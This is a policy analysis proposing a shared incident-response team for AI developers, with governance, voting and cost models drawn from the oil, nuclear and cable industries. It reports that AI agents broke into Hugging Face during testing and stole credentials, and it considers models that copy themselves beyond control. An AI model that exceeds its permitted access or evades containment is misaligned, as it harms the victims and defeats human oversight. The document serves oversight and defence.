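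In all three cases, the organisation running the agents noticed the unauthorised activity only days or weeks after it began. A team that waits for a call cannot do much about this delay. All three cases also involved agents in testing or internal use, and none caused known serious physical harm. The cases are a reasonable test of the first row of the table, but provide almost no evidence about stolen weights, shared flaws or open-weight models.

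### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Spilled oil is similar whichever company it comes from. Some is thicker and some evaporates faster, but a crew that has practised with one company's oil can usually clean up another's. The crew can start skimming without interviewing the company's engineers or reading its confidential records.

AI models are harder for outsiders to understand. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, has listed what independent investigators would need after a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, they would need, among other things, to run the models involved, read complete transcripts of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data. Nearly everything on the list belongs to the developer. For a deeper investigation, researchers would remove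 parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate after the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and one person from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators could describe the scope and terms. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

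The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that this was a brief review of specific questions, not a comprehensive search for the root cause. The review was probably still the best outside investigation available at the time. A shared team with no special access would have learned much less.

So the oil model is a poor guide to investigating why a model misbehaved, but a better one to the work done outside the developer. Hugging Face's staff did their forensics with their own server logs, ordinary security skills and an AI model that would read malicious code. They did not need to know that OpenAI had trained the model that broke in. Replacing stolen credentials is the same job whichever company's agent stole them. Tracing accounts across several services may be easier for a neutral outsider, because a service owner may not want to give its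 records to the company whose agent broke in.

However, a security contractor can do work that isn't specific to any developer, and OpenAI hired one, so companies don't need a new organisation for ordinary forensics. The best reason for a shared team is work that is particular to AI but common to several developers. The team could learn to search thousands of long agent transcripts, recognise which developer's model is behind an attack, and keep a vetted model and computing power ready for victims. A contractor could do this too, but probably only if someone paid it to stay prepared.

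This body would be much smaller than an oil spill responder. It would also have to keep learning, because a technique for interpreting one generation of models may not work on the next, whereas a ten-year-old skimmer still collects oil.

### Vetting outside experts in advance

Developers could reduce the knowledge problem by agreeing on a list of outside experts before an incident. The experts would pass background checks, sign confidentiality agreements and learn how each developer records what its agents do. Their employers would agree to release them for a set number of days a year. During an incident, the developer could not reopen the question of whether to trust them.

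*AI Security Priorities* recommends part of this, namely methods of vetting people who need access to sensitive AI capabilities. The vetting would have to convince developers that a visitor won't take secrets to a competitor, which is a separate concern from whether the visitor is a spy. Developers would probably accept academics and non-profit staff more readily than a rival's engineers, although the engineers may know more.

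Preparation could have saved time in the review at OpenAI. The three investigators first arrived on the evening of 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the break-in, and planned to stay for two days. They returned on 5 August to clarify how OpenAI had put together the data and to run more experiments, and again on 15 August because the earlier set of transcripts had been too limited. People who already knew the company's systems might have asked for the right data on the first visit. They would still have had a lot to examine, because METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to go through.

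A list costs far less than a full-time team, but the same few experts may be on everyone's list. Within weeks of each other, OpenAI engaged METR to review the Hugging Face incident and AISI said it intended to use METR for its own. Two incidents were manageable, but if five developers discovered the same flaw in one week, the list would provide much less help than it appeared to offer. The members could pay some experts to keep time free, which would make the list more expensive and more like a standing organisation.

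Experts who rely on invitations also have reasons to avoid offending the companies that invite them. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with companies and that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Experts would face less of this pressure if a common fund paid them and the developer had accepted in advance their right to be present.

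The list would work best alongside the small permanent staff that the Conficker volunteers' experience suggested. The experts would handle the parts of an investigation that require knowledge of a particular model.

### Whether part of a response is worth having

The table treats each action separately, but a response can fail because one action is missing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for governments. In capability-based planning, an established method in defence and homeland security, planners work out what an organisation must be able to do across many possible emergencies, without first deciding which is most likely. One reason is that forecasts can mislead. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate how people without symptoms would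 spread COVID-19.

The August paper applies the method to AI in four steps:

1. The researchers collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. For each class they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. This gives eight combinations (2³), and they looked for scenarios to fit each one.
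2. They defined a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They listed 65.
3. For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, they asked whether the scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.
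4. They ranked the capabilities under different rules. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

The combinations in the first step help planners avoid preparing only for the kind of disaster they have most in mind. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 concerned terrorism. Anyone who drafted a shared team's charter straight after July 2026 might similarly plan mostly for variations on the Hugging Face break-in.

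Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under most of the rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the outcome of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing a deployed model came first, at 32 per cent. This is a problem for a shared team, which would be good at coordination but would usually depend on the developer for containment.

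The researchers also found that some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, none of which had a substitute. A government with 11 of those 12 might therefore be little better off than one with none. Preparation also mattered most for loss of control, where the gap between what was needed and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for cyber threats. So a shared team whose main skill is forensics would be strongest on cyber threats, where governments can already improvise most.

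These results are very preliminary. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. A full set would pair all 65 capabilities with each of the 28 scenarios, giving 1,820 pairings, and would need several raters for each pairing. The researchers present the figures as illustrations of the method and treat the rankings as tentative. They also studied what governments need, so the figures are of limited direct use in deciding what companies should pool.

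The claim that one gap ruins the response seems too strong for many incidents in the table. Helping a hospital is valuable even if nobody finds the agent that attacked it. But the claim is plausible for a model that is still copying itself, because tracing most of the copies achieves little if nobody can switch off the rest.

A designer could use the method without waiting for better ratings. The third step's question about improvisation is particularly useful, because members should not pay a standing charge for something that people could improvise in time. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis beforehand. A shared team would apply this by going through the table and, for every action it cannot take itself, naming the person at each developer or cloud company who can, along with a deputy and a phone number that someone answers at night.

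## Choosing who runs and governs the organisation

Someone has to employ the response team, set its budget and decide when it starts work. AI developers could make these decisions themselves or leave them to independent directors or a government. Oil companies had the same choice, but crews can collect oil without judging anyone's conduct, whereas a team that reads an AI developer's logs may well discover that the developer ignored a warning.

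American nuclear operators, who have dealt with this problem for decades, use one organisation to criticise their safety and a separate one to send equipment in an emergency.

### How nuclear operators police each other

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that a similar accident had begun eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators caught it in time. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors knew about the danger, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

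The Kemeny commission wanted the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as changes to the federal regulator. Before the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it, and its board consists of utility executives. It spreads lessons from incidents and accredits training, but its best-known work is peer review:

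1. About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spend roughly two weeks at a plant, watching how people work.
2. They discuss the faults they find with the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive.
3. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.
4. INPO's president reveals the grades at a closed meeting of the industry's chief executives.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed much of INPO's influence to chief executives' embarrassment in front of their peers. Utilities also have a financial reason to cooperate, because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums. Federal law can also require each reactor operator to pay more than $100 million per reactor towards compensation for a severe accident at another operator's plant. Friedman's proposal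 for shared liability would give AI developers a similar stake in each other's safety.

Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO's president then told the utility's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the utility's two most senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have worked much better once the regulator had closed the plant.

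In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the earlier near miss, found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO's reviewers and federal inspectors had missed the damage. American plants have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in 1980, but regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so it's hard to know how much of the decline is due to INPO.

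### Shared equipment after Fukushima

INPO's founders were mainly trying to prevent accidents. The industry built a large shared stock of emergency equipment only after March 2011, when a tsunami cut off power to several reactors at Fukushima in Japan and their operators could not restore cooling in time.

A year later the NRC ordered American plants to plan a three-stage response to a long loss of power. They would first use installed equipment, then portable equipment kept on site, and finally equipment from elsewhere that could keep the reactor cool indefinitely. The operators decided to share the third stage and set up the Strategic Alliance for FLEX Emergency Response (SAFER). A company owned by the utilities runs it with a reactor supplier.

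SAFER opened centres in Memphis and Phoenix in 2014. Each keeps five sets of pumps, generators and other equipment, so that four are ready while the fifth is in maintenance. SAFER plans to deliver a set to any American plant within 24 hours. The equipment has standard fittings so that it can be connected at any of them. The plant's operator remains in charge of the emergency.

A common format for agent logs might be the AI equivalent of a standard hose fitting. METR's investigators had to return to OpenAI partly because their first set of transcripts was too limited. Responders would lose less time if they knew in advance what records each developer kept and could read them with the same tools.

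INPO grades plants, and a separate organisation, SAFER, supplies the emergency pumps. A plant manager can therefore ask for a pump without prompting a new assessment of the plant.

### What AI developers lack

In 1979 most American utilities had regional monopolies, so they could not win customers from a neighbour that had an accident, though they could lose public support. AI developers also have some interest in each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring stricter laws for all. But a rival could also gain customers from the disaster, and the engineers it sent to help could learn something valuable.

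The nuclear industry also had a much clearer idea of good practice than the AI industry does. Reactors change slowly, and an experienced operator can recognise a badly run control room. AI companies replace their models within months, and researchers disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. This is a serious obstacle to peer review but a smaller one for a response team, which can help a company replace stolen passwords without assessing its practices.

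The most important difference is that every reactor operator needs a licence from the NRC, which can close the plant. The NRC inspects plants itself and publishes its findings, which makes it easier to accept that INPO keeps its reviews secret. It also created the demand for SAFER by requiring operators to arrange outside equipment. American AI developers have no equivalent regulator and no mutual insurer like the utilities', and some developers of open-weight models are outside the country.

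### The White House Accord

The closest thing American developers have to a common set of safety duties is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX, signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls. The signatories added dates at a meeting with the White House's AI task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

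| Layer | What each company promised | Date | Possible use in an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and keep them from entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Earlier detection |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December | Staff who know where to find the evidence |
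| External auditor | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December | An outsider who already knows the company's systems |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January | Directors who can put pressure on executives |

None of these layers creates shared response capacity. If all six companies keep their promises, there will be six internal teams and up to six auditors, none of them required to help another company or a victim. The audits also have no completion date.

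The auditors could still make a later response easier. They will have signed confidentiality agreements and learned how each company keeps its records, so they would be good candidates for the list of vetted experts. But an auditor that had approved a company's controls shouldn't investigate why those controls failed. The companies could avoid this conflict by using one another's auditors in an emergency, if the contracts allowed it.

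The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They could add an arrangement for outside help to the minimum controls for each company, as a voluntary version of the response plan requirement for oil. The public list of commitments includes no such arrangement. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls due in January concern monitoring models, including whether they access systems in unexpected ways.

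The Accord has no legal force. Donald Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. But the text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The agreement is useful mainly because it has brought together leaders of six major companies. INPO also depended on chief executives' personal attention.

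### Possible hosts

The Frontier Model Forum could probably start soonest. Its members have been sharing information under their agreement since March 2025, and it has already built the legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. The Frontier Model Forum limits the agreement to three kinds of information:

- **Flaws**, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards or poison its training data.
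- **Threats**, such as the identity or methods of someone trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Members may use the information they receive for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. One is improving threat detection, so a member that recognised an attack could probably tell the others what to look for in their logs. But Hugging Face is not a member and could not have used the agreement in July. The agreement also doesn't give anyone the right to enter a company or question its staff. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but doesn't describe them. It wants to admit more developers and is exploring ways to share information with governments.

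A response team inside the Forum would benefit from having Amazon, Google and Microsoft as members, because they can shut down the machines they rent out. The main argument against putting the team there is that the Forum also represents its members in policy debates. In 2011, the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill recommended an INPO-like safety institute for offshore drilling, but thought the American Petroleum Institute unsuitable to run it because of its record as a lobbyist. The industry set up its safety centre within the American Petroleum Institute anyway. The Forum would need to give a response team its own board and budget to avoid the same criticism.

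Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation to test powerful models before release. He expected most of its funding to come from industry. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel those who break them.

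The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the three companies wanted to launch the authority without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first sought a body with federal oversight, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the administration. The authority does not appear to have launched by early December.

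FINRA's power depends on government backing, which the companies have left out of their version of the model. A government agency supervises FINRA, and federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, so expulsion can end a broker's business. An AI developer that quit a voluntary authority could carry on training models. The companies have not said what powers the new authority would have.

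*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, in Chinese) reports that the authority would support outside testing, accredit auditors, set rules for reporting incidents and specify how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself, or how to divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests.

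Rules for reporting would help a response team, but none of this is incident response. If the authority added a response team, it would also have a conflict of interest, because it might have to respond to an incident involving a model it had tested and passed. SAFER's separation from INPO is a better precedent.

Membership is another problem. Meta and many developers of open-weight models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to competitors, and the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. A response team would be easier to defend if any developer could join at a published price, but the accusation would still be somewhat credible if three companies wrote the rules.

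The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has almost the opposite membership. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that the Open Secure AI Alliance, which drafted the SAFE proposal, had more than 100 members, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped the Linux Foundation write the proposal, and the foundation promised that no single vendor would control the exchange.

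SAFE would collect incident reports on commercial and open-source systems, look for failures shared by several organisations and publish advice. This makes it a promising place to learn from incidents, and a better one than the Forum for victims to be heard. But in two of the three incidents in the previous section, every agent that took unauthorised action ran on an OpenAI model, and in the third they ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. An exchange without those companies would have had trouble getting the logs. As of August, SAFE was still a draft for public comment.

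An information-sharing centre for the AI sector, which the White House's AI Action Plan called for, would be a more conventional choice. It isn't clear that one has opened. A June 2026 executive order includes a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Either body could pass on warnings but, like the banks' sharing centre, FS-ISAC, would probably leave the repair work to others.

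The last existing option is a government institute. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, recommends giving AI safety and security institutes formal powers to respond to crises and the funding to use them. Governments would define in advance what triggers those powers and place the powers under democratic control. The study also recommends that developers build crisis coordination into existing industry bodies. These recommendations are compatible because a government can order people to act while an industry body finds engineers with the necessary skills.

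An institute could help victims who pay nothing, and it has no product to protect. But it would have to compete with developers for staff and might struggle to investigate a company in another country. It could also be the source of an incident, as the UK AI Security Institute was in July.

| Host | Mandate | Members | Money | Powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Share safety information and develop guidance | Six large companies | Industry | Can restrict the use of shared information | Operating |
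| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Set standards for tests, incident reports and audits | Three founders, others undecided | Probably mostly industry | Undecided | Planned |
| SAFE | Collect reports and publish lessons | Would draw on an alliance of over 100 organisations | Unclear | Deadlines for those who join | Draft, at last report |
| AI sharing centre | Pass on warnings | Unclear | Unclear | Probably few | Proposed, with no clear sign of a launch |
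| Government institute | Test models and study risks | None | Taxes | Depends on national law | Several operating, mostly without a formal response role |
| New independent company | Respond to incidents | Any developer that pays | Standing charge | Those its members grant by contract | Hypothetical |

A new company seems the best option in theory partly because nobody has had to negotiate its membership yet. Wilkinson and colleagues found that governance after a crisis works best when it can use existing institutions and expertise. A reasonable compromise would be a small independent company that used the Forum's channels to reach developers and sent its lessons to SAFE. If the Standards Authority opens, it could accept membership of the company as one way to meet its standards.

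### Legal form, board and votes

The rest of this design is an original proposal that borrows from the oil, cable and nuclear organisations.

The customers of a member-owned company, like Oil Spill Response Limited, watch its costs closely, but they can also cut its budget after an unwelcome report. An independent non-profit, like the Marine Spill Response Corporation (MSRC), is harder to punish but takes longer to set up. MSRC was still buying ships more than two years after oil companies pledged the money for it. The members could instead hire a security company through a committee, as Atlantic cable owners hire ships. This could probably begin within months, but the contractor would be reluctant to upset its largest customers.

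The best option is probably a non-profit that employs the director and a small permanent staff, and at first hires contractors for ordinary forensics. The non-profit would own its tools and records, so it could replace a contractor without starting again.

The organisation's board could have nine directors. Five would be independent, member developers would choose three, and potential victims, such as hospitals and hosting platforms, would choose one. FINRA's rules similarly require more public governors than industry governors. The developers' three directors would bring technical knowledge and question extravagant spending, but could not outvote the other six. Each of the three would leave the room when the board discussed an incident at their own company or a direct competitor.

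Members would vote on the overall budget, and the board would decide how to spend it. Votes in proportion to fees seem fair, but they work badly in a small group. Suppose five members pay 35, 25, 20, 10 and 10 per cent of the budget:

- If votes follow fees and a simple majority wins, the two largest members control the budget with 60 per cent.
- If votes follow fees and a motion needs two-thirds, as in the Atlantic cable agreement, the largest member has a veto. The other four have only 65 per cent between them.
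- If each member has one vote, as at the Marine Well Containment Company, the three smallest can approve a budget for which the other two pay 60 per cent.

Requiring a majority of both members and fees avoids all three results. The two largest companies would need one more to agree, and the three smallest could not spend the others' money without support from at least one of them. But deadlock would be more likely, so the previous year's budget should continue until members agree on a new one.

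### Who may order a call-out

If only the affected developer can call the team, the developer may call too late, or not at all, for fear of bad publicity. But if any member can send the team into a rival's offices, companies will worry about false alarms and leaked secrets, and may refuse to join.

The charter can separate access to the victim's systems from access to the developer's. A victim should be able to call in the team to examine its machines without asking any developer. Members and approved testers should be able to report a suspected incident, and the team's director could then ask every developer to search its logs. Such a search would have been the most useful step in the Hugging Face case.

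Entering a developer's systems is more intrusive. The developer would normally have to invite the team, but the membership contract could require access without an invitation if the director and two independent board members agreed that serious harm was likely. Getting their agreement would be slower than leaving the decision to the director, though the board members could decide by telephone. A developer could still break the contract by refusing, since a private team cannot force its way into a data centre.

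A government could direct the response if the law gave it the kind of control that the Coast Guard has over oil spills. It could then deal with a developer that refused to act, and give the team clear authority to help victims who are not members. But officials might set the wrong priorities, such as protecting a government department before a hospital, or take command without understanding the AI model.

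The power should therefore be narrow, with written triggers, and officials should use the team through its director. In the United States, the task force behind the Accord would be an obvious first contact. The director of national intelligence chairs it, and it adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). But foreign governments may not want American intelligence officials to have access to a breach of their systems, so the team would need a separate agreement with each of the main countries where it worked.

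### When members investigate themselves

Developers that pay for the team and choose some of its directors might control the investigation of their own failures. Without falsifying anything, a company could limit the dates that investigators examine, remove awkward passages by calling them confidential, or support a director known for lenient reports. METR accepted limits on dates and content when it reviewed OpenAI's agents.

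The conflict of interest is most serious when a decision by senior managers caused the incident. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that had to negotiate next year's budget with the same executives might prefer to focus its report on a technical cause, such as a faulty network setting, rather than on their decisions.

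Independent directors could protect the head of the response team from dismissal and refuse a member's request to narrow an inquiry. But they work part-time and depend on the staff for information. If the founding companies choose them, they may also come from the small group of people who already advise the industry. A single fixed term and a nominating committee outside the industry would make them more credible, though neither would give them access to a company's records.

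Government observers could see the unedited findings, which would make it harder for a company to hide a serious failure from the authorities. Observers would be less useful if their government had reasons to protect a national champion. Engineers might also speak less openly in front of them, because anything they admitted could reach a regulator the same day. Observers should probably attend board meetings and receive final reports, but stay out of interviews during the emergency.

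A separate investigator would deal with the conflict most directly. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts, but the board determines the probable cause. An equivalent body for AI could also examine the response team's mistakes, which the team should not judge itself. A separate body would cost more, and it might disagree with the response team about whether to restart a system or preserve it as evidence. A public investigator can also lose its independence quickly, as happened when the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board in early 2025.

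The response team can stop an attack without finding its root cause, so it should preserve evidence, record what everyone did and hand both to the investigator. Leaving the investigation to someone else would also make it easier for a developer to call for help early, much as a nuclear operator can request a pump from SAFER without asking INPO for a new grade. Until a government creates a suitable investigator, the independent directors could appoint an outside panel for each serious incident and pay it with money that members cannot withdraw.

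A duty to publish is cheaper and could begin immediately. INPO's secrecy encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking the quality of its reviews. An AI response team would have a weaker justification for the same secrecy without a public regulator doing parallel inspections. It could publish a factual timeline within 30 days, the period SAFE proposes for preliminary reports, and delay publishing details that would help an attacker.

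The developer could ask for redactions to protect privacy or trade secrets, or to avoid revealing an unfixed flaw, but an independent director would decide. The timeline should state how many passages the director removed and why. It should also record any refusal to give the team access, since a company that can keep its refusal secret has little reason to cooperate.

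## Sharing the cost and dealing with firms that do not pay

Frontier developers could easily afford a shared response team, but each would rather the others paid. How much they save by sharing depends on how often several of them need help at once, and nobody has enough data to estimate that. The inputs below are therefore illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### How much developers save by sharing

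Suppose six developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of needing a team in a given year, and each call-out occupies a team for the whole year. The chance that exactly k developers need help is C(6, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(6 − k), where C(6, k) is the number of ways to choose k developers from six.

| Developers that need help | Chance in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 53.14% |
| One | 35.43% |
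| Two | 9.84% |
| Three or more | 1.59% |

If each of the six developers kept its own team, each team would be idle nine years out of ten. Two shared teams are enough in 98.4 per cent of years. At $4 million a year for an eight-person team, sharing would cut the annual cost from $24 million to $8 million.

The 10 per cent figure may well be too low, since OpenAI's models alone were involved in three known incidents in June and July 2026. At 30 per cent, two teams would be enough in only 74 per cent of years. But most call-outs would probably last weeks or months, which makes overlap less likely.

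The assumption that incidents are independent matters more than either of these guesses. If every incident came from a flaw common to all six developers' models, nobody would need help in nine years out of ten, and all six would need it in the tenth. Two teams would be enough only in the years when nobody needed help. To guarantee help for everyone, the developers would need six teams, so they would save nothing by sharing.

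Even a small risk of a common flaw makes it much more likely that a developer needing help will find both teams busy. If each developer's 10 per cent includes a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that affects all six at once, and the other causes remain independent, that likelihood rises from about 3 per cent to 15 per cent. The higher figure is somewhat too pessimistic, because one team could analyse a common flaw and give the results to everyone. But each developer would still have to contain its own incident, and the team could not visit all six in the same week.

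### An illustrative budget

An organisation with two teams might cost about $30 million a year:

| Item | Assumption | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 24 people at $500,000 each: two teams of eight, and eight others to manage, build tools and maintain contacts | 12 |
| Outside experts | 1,000 reserved days at $3,000 each | 3 |
| Computing power | About 230 AI chips, reserved all year at $2.50 an hour each | 5 |
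| Exercises | A drill with each member and one joint exercise | 2 |
| Offices, security and insurance | Rough allowance | 3 |
| Reserve | Annual payments until it holds $15 million | 5 |
| Total | | 30 |

The estimate of staff costs is the most likely to be wrong, because the organisation would compete with AI developers for the same people. If each employee cost $1 million, the total would be $42 million.

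Either amount is tiny for the largest developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it spends $30 million about every seven hours.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger fund to pay for outside tests of AI models. Companies might each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on the company it was judging. One contribution at the top of that range would more than cover the response organisation's budget.

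Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies should help pay for shared testing tools, but not for writing the standards that will govern those companies. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for the credit ratings of their own products before the 2008 financial crisis. By the same logic, members could reasonably pay for everything in the table, but money for investigating their conduct should ideally come from elsewhere.

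### Dividing the bill

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI used the most, about 1.74 million, and SpaceX's AI lab used the least, about 615,000.

Revenue is harder to compare. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August, but gives no comparable figures for the labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX. In the revenue column below, those three therefore each pay an equal share, and OpenAI and Anthropic split the remaining $12 million.

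| Developer | Equal shares ($ million) | By revenue ($ million) | By computing power ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.0 | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Anthropic | 6.0 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Meta | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| SpaceX | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

SpaceX would have the best reason to object to equal shares, because it would pay twice as much as it would if costs were split by computing power. Equal shares are simple and leave nothing to audit, but they would discourage smaller developers from joining.

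Anthropic would object to charges based on revenue. When customers buy its models through a cloud company, it counts everything they pay, whereas OpenAI counts only the part it receives, so the same sale could lead to different charges. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test and earned OpenAI nothing. And revenue changes very quickly. Anthropic's was running at only $9 billion a year at the end of 2025.

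OpenAI and Google would object to dividing the cost by computing power. They could also dispute the figures, because developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the estimates often rely on electricity capacity and spending, with some guesswork. Google DeepMind's plausible range is about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents. If the other estimates stayed the same, its bill could be from $5.4 million to $10.8 million.

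Training compute alone would be a better guide to how capable a developer's models are, but no public figures allow a fair comparison. Epoch AI's estimates include the computing power used to serve customers, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025. Developers would also argue about whether research experiments count as training. An auditor could settle this using a written definition of training and the developers' confidential records.

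The rule should count the computing power a developer uses, whoever owns it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Koivula and Tlaie's formula uses capital spending, so it would tend to overcharge companies that build their own data centres.

A reasonable compromise would be to divide a third of the budget equally and the rest in proportion to audited computing power. SpaceX would then pay $4.0 million and OpenAI $7.7 million. Neither would be fully satisfied, but the difference is probably too small to justify a long negotiation.

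### Why a developer might let the others pay

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one developer's carelessness could devastate the industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every frontier developer, because they share a reputation. If the response team limits the damage from one developer's incident, the others benefit whether or not they paid.

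Let S be the yearly value of this spillover to each developer, and A the value of guaranteed access to the team, which only members receive. A member gains A + S minus the standing charge. A developer that stays out gains S if the organisation survives without it, and nothing if it doesn't. It will therefore join in either of two cases:

- A is greater than the standing charge.
- A + S is greater than the standing charge, and the organisation would close if the developer refused to join.

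Suppose A is $4 million, S is $5 million, and members split the $30 million budget equally:

| Paying members | Standing charge ($ million) | Gain for each member ($ million) | Gain for each developer outside ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 6.0 | 3.0 | None outside |
| Four | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Three | 10.0 | −1.0, so they close it | 0 |

The organisation is worth $45 million a year to the five developers together, 1.5 times its cost. But if all five belong, any one of them can increase its gain from $3 million to $5 million by leaving. A second developer would not then leave, because the remaining three would close the organisation, so the stable result is four paying members and one free-rider. Since every developer would prefer to be the free-rider, they may also spend years waiting for each other and never start the organisation.

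A founding contract that takes effect only when all five developers have signed could help, because each would know that its refusal would stop the plan. This works less well after the launch, when the other four would carry on if one left, so the contract should also limit when members can leave, as the cable agreements do.

These values are invented. A could be much lower for the largest developers because they already have their own staff and can hire contractors, so guaranteed access is worth to them only what the shared team adds beyond that.

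### Comparing the remedies

There are six main ways to make free-riding less attractive:

| Remedy | What happens to a developer that stays out | Who has to act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help non-members | It gets no team | The organisation | Victims suffer too |
| Charge non-members more | It gets a large bill after an incident | The organisation | It may delay its call |
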